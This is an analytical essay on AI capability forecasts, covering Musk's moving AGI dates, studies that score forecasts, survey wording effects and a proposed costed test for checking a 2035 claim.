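Elon Musk has given the longest series of dates. In March 2024 he posted on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year and smarter than all humans combined by 2029, as FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'* reported. His later dates for all humans combined were:

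| When Musk spoke or wrote | Date he gave | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | By 2029 | About 5 |
| December 2024 | Almost certainly by 2030 | About 5 |
| January 2026 | 2030 or 2031 | About 5 |
| June 2026 | 2030 or 2031 | 4 or 5 |
| July 2026 | Within five years, with a "may" | Up to 5 |

The January entry comes from Musk's appearance at Davos, where he said "call it five years from now", according to the World Economic Forum transcript. In a podcast reported by Fortune the same month, he was confident about 2030. The July entry comes from The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. His predicted date has moved later about as fast as time has passed. If the event happened in 2031, the error would still be small for so large a forecast.

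Musk has also moved his date for AI that is smarter than any one person. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reports that in April 2024 he expected it around the end of 2025. At Davos in January 2026, he expected it by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. Both times he expected AI to pass everyone about four years after it passed any one person, so by his own forecast those four years had not yet begun at the time of Davos.

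The forecast for 2025 is harder to judge. jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, called it "mostly false" but added that AI's uneven abilities made it difficult to evaluate. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists it as missed. Musk has a case if "smarter than any one human" means better than the best all-rounder, because by then the best model probably outscored any single person on Humanity's Last Exam. But he was clearly wrong if it means better than every person at every task, because leading systems still sometimes miscounted the objects in a picture. Musk did not say which he meant, though in January 2026 he again placed the event in the future, which suggests he didn't think it had happened.

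The reasons Musk gave in 2024 don't help to choose between the two meanings. Marcus quotes him in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* as citing software breakthroughs and AI hardware that was growing at least tenfold a year. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against the forecast, and Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. Musk had not replied days later, according to Marcus's *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*. A bet would have forced the two sides to agree on a test and a judge.

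### Forecasts that could be scored

Many other forecasts about AI did come with a measure. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared such forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd thinks a reader who took the leaders' six-month predictions and allowed six to 18 months for them to come true would have done well.

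| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working hours | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
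| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Two other studies that scored forecasts had partly similar results. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions from a 2022 tournament and finds that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of computer security skills.

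Yet jessicata found that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, and AI Forecast Ledger counted only one of its five settled forecasts as correct. I expect some of the difference comes from who made the forecasts. Both collections select notable public predictions, and jessicata notes that people who make them tend to expect a lot from AI. Todd mostly used panels that answered set questions. The subjects also differ, since Todd's examples are largely benchmark scores and revenue, while three of the ledger's four misses are about work: radiologists becoming obsolete, AI agents joining the workforce and AI writing 90% of code. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd says they were right.

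A forecast can include a number and a date and still be hard to check. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. jessicata marked this "false in the relevant sense", and readers then argued about whether Amodei had meant lines of code or economically useful code, and Anthropic or the whole industry. The ledger's one hit, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, was easier to settle because the contest publishes a cutoff for gold. The cutoff that year was 35 points out of 42, and Google DeepMind's system scored 35.

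Where no contest exists, the two sides of a bet can set the rules themselves, such as a spending limit or a judge. jessicata lists a bet on whether, within five years, AI will be able to write number theory papers good enough for a leading journal, using at most $100,000 of computing per paper. In another bet, the two sides agreed that a particular mathematician will decide at the end of 2030 whether AI has produced any interesting research.

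Todd derived the correction for company leaders from predictions about the next few months, most of which had a clear result. Applying it to Musk's five-year forecast would turn 2031 into a range from 2031 to 2041, but nobody knows whether it holds for a claim about all of humanity.

### How wording moves the date

Small changes in a question can move its answer by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Some forecast when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others forecast when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

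An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation too. The forecast date for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but it was 69 years later. The 2016 and 2022 surveys produced similar gaps.

Grace and colleagues don't know the reason but suggest several. People who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about real jobs may have made automation seem harder. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may have estimated when employers would use the machines rather than when the machines could do the job.

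The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Half the researchers gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave the chance for fixed years, such as 10 or 20 years ahead, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. Grace and colleagues gave the two forms equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate.

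A 2019 survey, reprinted in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used a more precise definition, asking about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than a typical paid worker of 2019. This specifies the share of tasks, the reference group and the reference date, but not how much the machines may cost or who decides whether they meet the definition.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) adds those two. In spring 2026 the institute asked its panel about an AI system on public sale that beats the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost at most five times as much as the human work. The median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

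These dates are earlier than unconditional forecasts would be, because the institute asked the experts to assume that the event happens before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. A 50% chance overall therefore corresponds to 62.5% on the conditional forecast (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the experts' 50% chance by 2050 and 75% chance by 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. This estimate is rough, because it treats separate medians as one person's forecast.

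The institute also asked when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. This is an easy way to get a verdict, but it measures opinion, and a panel could notice a change late or be misled by a good demonstration. The main text of the institute's own article sets the milestone at the 90th percentile, but a footnote sets it at better than "the top human performance" on most non-physical tasks.

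In November 2026, Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028. Minimal AGI means matching a typical person at cognitive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. That is a much lower standard than matching a strong professional in every office occupation, so Legg and the panel could in principle both be right.

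Legg and the panel probably do disagree, though, and wording explains only some of the gap between the headlines. Legg expects full AGI, which would include exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI. Counting from 2028, that is 2031 to 2034. Full AGI sounds at least as hard as the panel's milestone, yet Legg's dates are 16 to 19 years earlier than the experts' median.

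### A checkable version of the 2035 claim

Altman's sentence already has a reference date and a deadline. To make it checkable, a forecaster has to fix the rest. Here is one complete version:

| What to fix | Choice |
|---|---|
| Reading of knowledge | Joint capability, limited to work that people can hand over as text, data, code or designs |
| Reference group | For each task, 50 specialists from any country, organised however they like |
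| Reference date | 31 December 2025 |
| Task sample | 100 projects, five in each of 20 fields |
| Time limit | Four weeks, with 160 hours of work per specialist and at most 40 per user |
| User | 300 randomly chosen adults from around the world, three for each task, with one hour of training |
| Budget | $100 of AI per user, in 2025 dollars |
| Tools | Specialists: software, libraries and open-weight AI models from before the reference date. Users: the internet and any AI on public sale in 2035, but no human help |
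| Judges | Five other specialists per task, who don't know who produced which result |
| Pass mark | At least three judges rate the user's result as good as the team's, or better |
| Share of tasks | At least two of the three users pass on at least 90 of the 100 tasks |

The forecast then reads: "By 31 December 2035, ordinary adults with $100 of AI will match teams of 50 specialists from 2025 on at least 90 of 100 four-week projects." The forecaster adds a probability.

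Using 50 specialists is a compromise. DeepMind's bar of tens of thousands of experts working for a decade is closer to the best humanity could do, but nobody could afford to run a project of that size 100 times. Organisers could repeat a few projects with 500 people to see how much a larger group raises the standard.

They would also have to run the human half soon, preferably in 2027. By 2035 few specialists will be able to set aside ten years of new methods, and those who started work after 2025 will never have worked without them. Even in 2027 the teams will know some things that nobody knew in 2025, which makes the test slightly harder for AI. The organisers would then lock away the projects and the teams' results for eight years.

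They could draw the projects at random from work that organisations paid teams to do in 2025, such as planning a bus network or auditing a hospital's drug purchases. They would change the names and figures so that nobody could look up the answer, and put all the local facts in the file. The test would therefore measure what people can do with local knowledge once someone has collected it, and would leave out most of the local knowledge that Hayek described.

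The judges need to be able to declare a tie. If they always had to pick a winner, two equally good results would each win about half the time, and an AI exactly as good as the teams would pass on about 50 tasks.

A budget of $100 is a little under a tenth of the world's monthly economic output per person. That is still a lot of money for many people, but a much higher budget would make the word "anyone" hard to defend. How much AI $100 buys in 2035 depends mainly on how fast prices fall.

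The rule about users is stricter than it looks. If each user has the same independent chance q of passing, the chance that at least two of three pass is:

3q² − 2q³

For this to reach 90%, q has to be about 80%, which means an ordinary adult would have to match the specialists four times out of five. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, people using a chatbot named a relevant condition only about a third of the time.

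### What the test would cost

Most of the money would go to the specialists. The hourly rates here are assumptions and would vary a lot by country and field.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist teams | 100 tasks × 50 people × 160 hours × $100 | $80 million |
| Preparing the projects | 100 tasks × 200 hours × $150 | $3 million |
| Judging | 100 tasks × 5 judges × 40 hours × $150 | $3 million |
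| Users' time | 300 people × 40 hours × $25 | $300,000 |
| Users' AI | 300 people × $100 | $30,000 |
| Total | | About $86 million |

Administration, translation and eight years of secure storage would add to this cost, but it would still be small compared with spending on AI. If spending on AI chips and data centres reaches $1 trillion in 2026, companies will spend $86 million about every 45 minutes.

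Running a quarter of the projects would cost about a quarter as much, but the result would be less reliable. If an AI's true success rate were 90%, the standard error would be 3 percentage points with 100 projects and 6 with 25. An AI good enough to pass could then easily score 84%.

Getting a probability for the finished forecast has become much cheaper. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) recalls that a team of superforecasters would have cost thousands of dollars and taken weeks, and notes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. Researchers don't yet know how well this carries over to unusual questions, such as one about a test nine years away.

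### The same AI under other rules

Suppose the organisers run the test in 2035 and all three users pass on 60 tasks, exactly two pass on 32, and one passes on the remaining eight. At least two users then pass on 92 tasks, so the forecast is correct.

But Altman wrote "anyone", so a reasonable organiser might have required all three users to pass. Under that rule, the AI succeeds on only 60 tasks.

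Another organiser might have insisted on breadth, because "everyone in 2025" includes good people in every field, and required four passes out of five in each field. If the eight failures were split evenly between mediation and curriculum design, the forecast would also be wrong under that rule.

| Rule | What the AI achieved | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three users pass, on 90 tasks overall | 92 tasks | Correct |
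| All three users pass, on 90 tasks overall | 60 tasks | Wrong |
| Two of three users pass, on four of five tasks in every field | 18 of 20 fields | Wrong |

All three rules fit Altman's sentence, and the organisers could switch between them without collecting new results. They therefore have to choose one before the test, because afterwards supporters and critics could each pick a rule that suited them.

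### Whether any specification captures the claim

Altman might reasonably object that this isn't what he meant. All living people together accumulate 8,000 hours, the amount a team works on a project, in about four thousandths of a second. People also make discoveries that take decades, argue about what is worth doing, and know things about their own streets that aren't in any project file.

The specification is still useful because it could disprove the claim. If an ordinary adult with AI can't match 50 specialists for a month, that adult doesn't have the joint capability of eight billion people. A pass would establish something new and important about AI, but it wouldn't establish that one person had everyone's joint capability.

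Precise rules also tempt people to optimize for the rules themselves. Alexander complains that people who run prediction markets are always "gaming resolution criteria", and a developer could train a model on four-week projects with tidy files. Keeping the tasks secret would help, but companies could still concentrate on that general kind of work.

Forecasters can reduce both problems by using several partial tests and reporting the results side by side. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes the nearest existing example, a bet between Marcus and Brundage. They list ten tasks, and a panel of judges will decide whether AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it can't. A bet needs a single verdict, but a forecaster could drop the eight-task threshold and publish all ten results.

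For the 2035 claim, the set might look like this:

| Partial test | What it measures | Result that counts as a match |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 projects | An ordinary user against expert teams | 90 projects |
| Open problems | The quality of the best work | AI solves at least half of ten long-standing problems in each of ten sciences |
| Copies for $100 | The amount of thinking | 8.2 billion human-equivalents for one hour |
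| Search for weak points | Breadth | Ten expert teams search for three months and find no ordinary desk task that AI fails |
| Forced choice | Value to organisations | Most would rather lose their outside experts than their AI |

Legg proposed the search for weak points and would give the searchers access to every detail of the system. The last row adapts a definition in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which describes an AI coder so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A forced choice like this can cover work that nobody knows how to score, but it would be a poor test on its own, since organisations might keep the AI only because it is cheaper.

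An AI system could well pass some of these tests and fail others. It might solve most of the open problems while ordinary users struggled with a bus timetable. A single verdict would hide this kind of unevenness, which made Musk's 2025 forecast so hard to grade.

With several tests, though, a forecaster can point to whichever one came out well. To prevent this, the forecaster should give a probability for every row in advance. A common way to score such forecasts, the Brier score, averages the squared distance between each probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose someone gives the five rows 50%, 80%, 10%, 20% and 70%, and AI passes only the second and the fifth:

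(0.5² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3²) ÷ 5 = 0.086

A lower score is better, and a person who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. The score weights all five tests equally, which the forecaster may not accept, so it would also help to know which failures would count against the main claim. For instance, Musk could say now whether he would admit he was wrong if the search for weak points still found ordinary desk tasks at the end of 2031.
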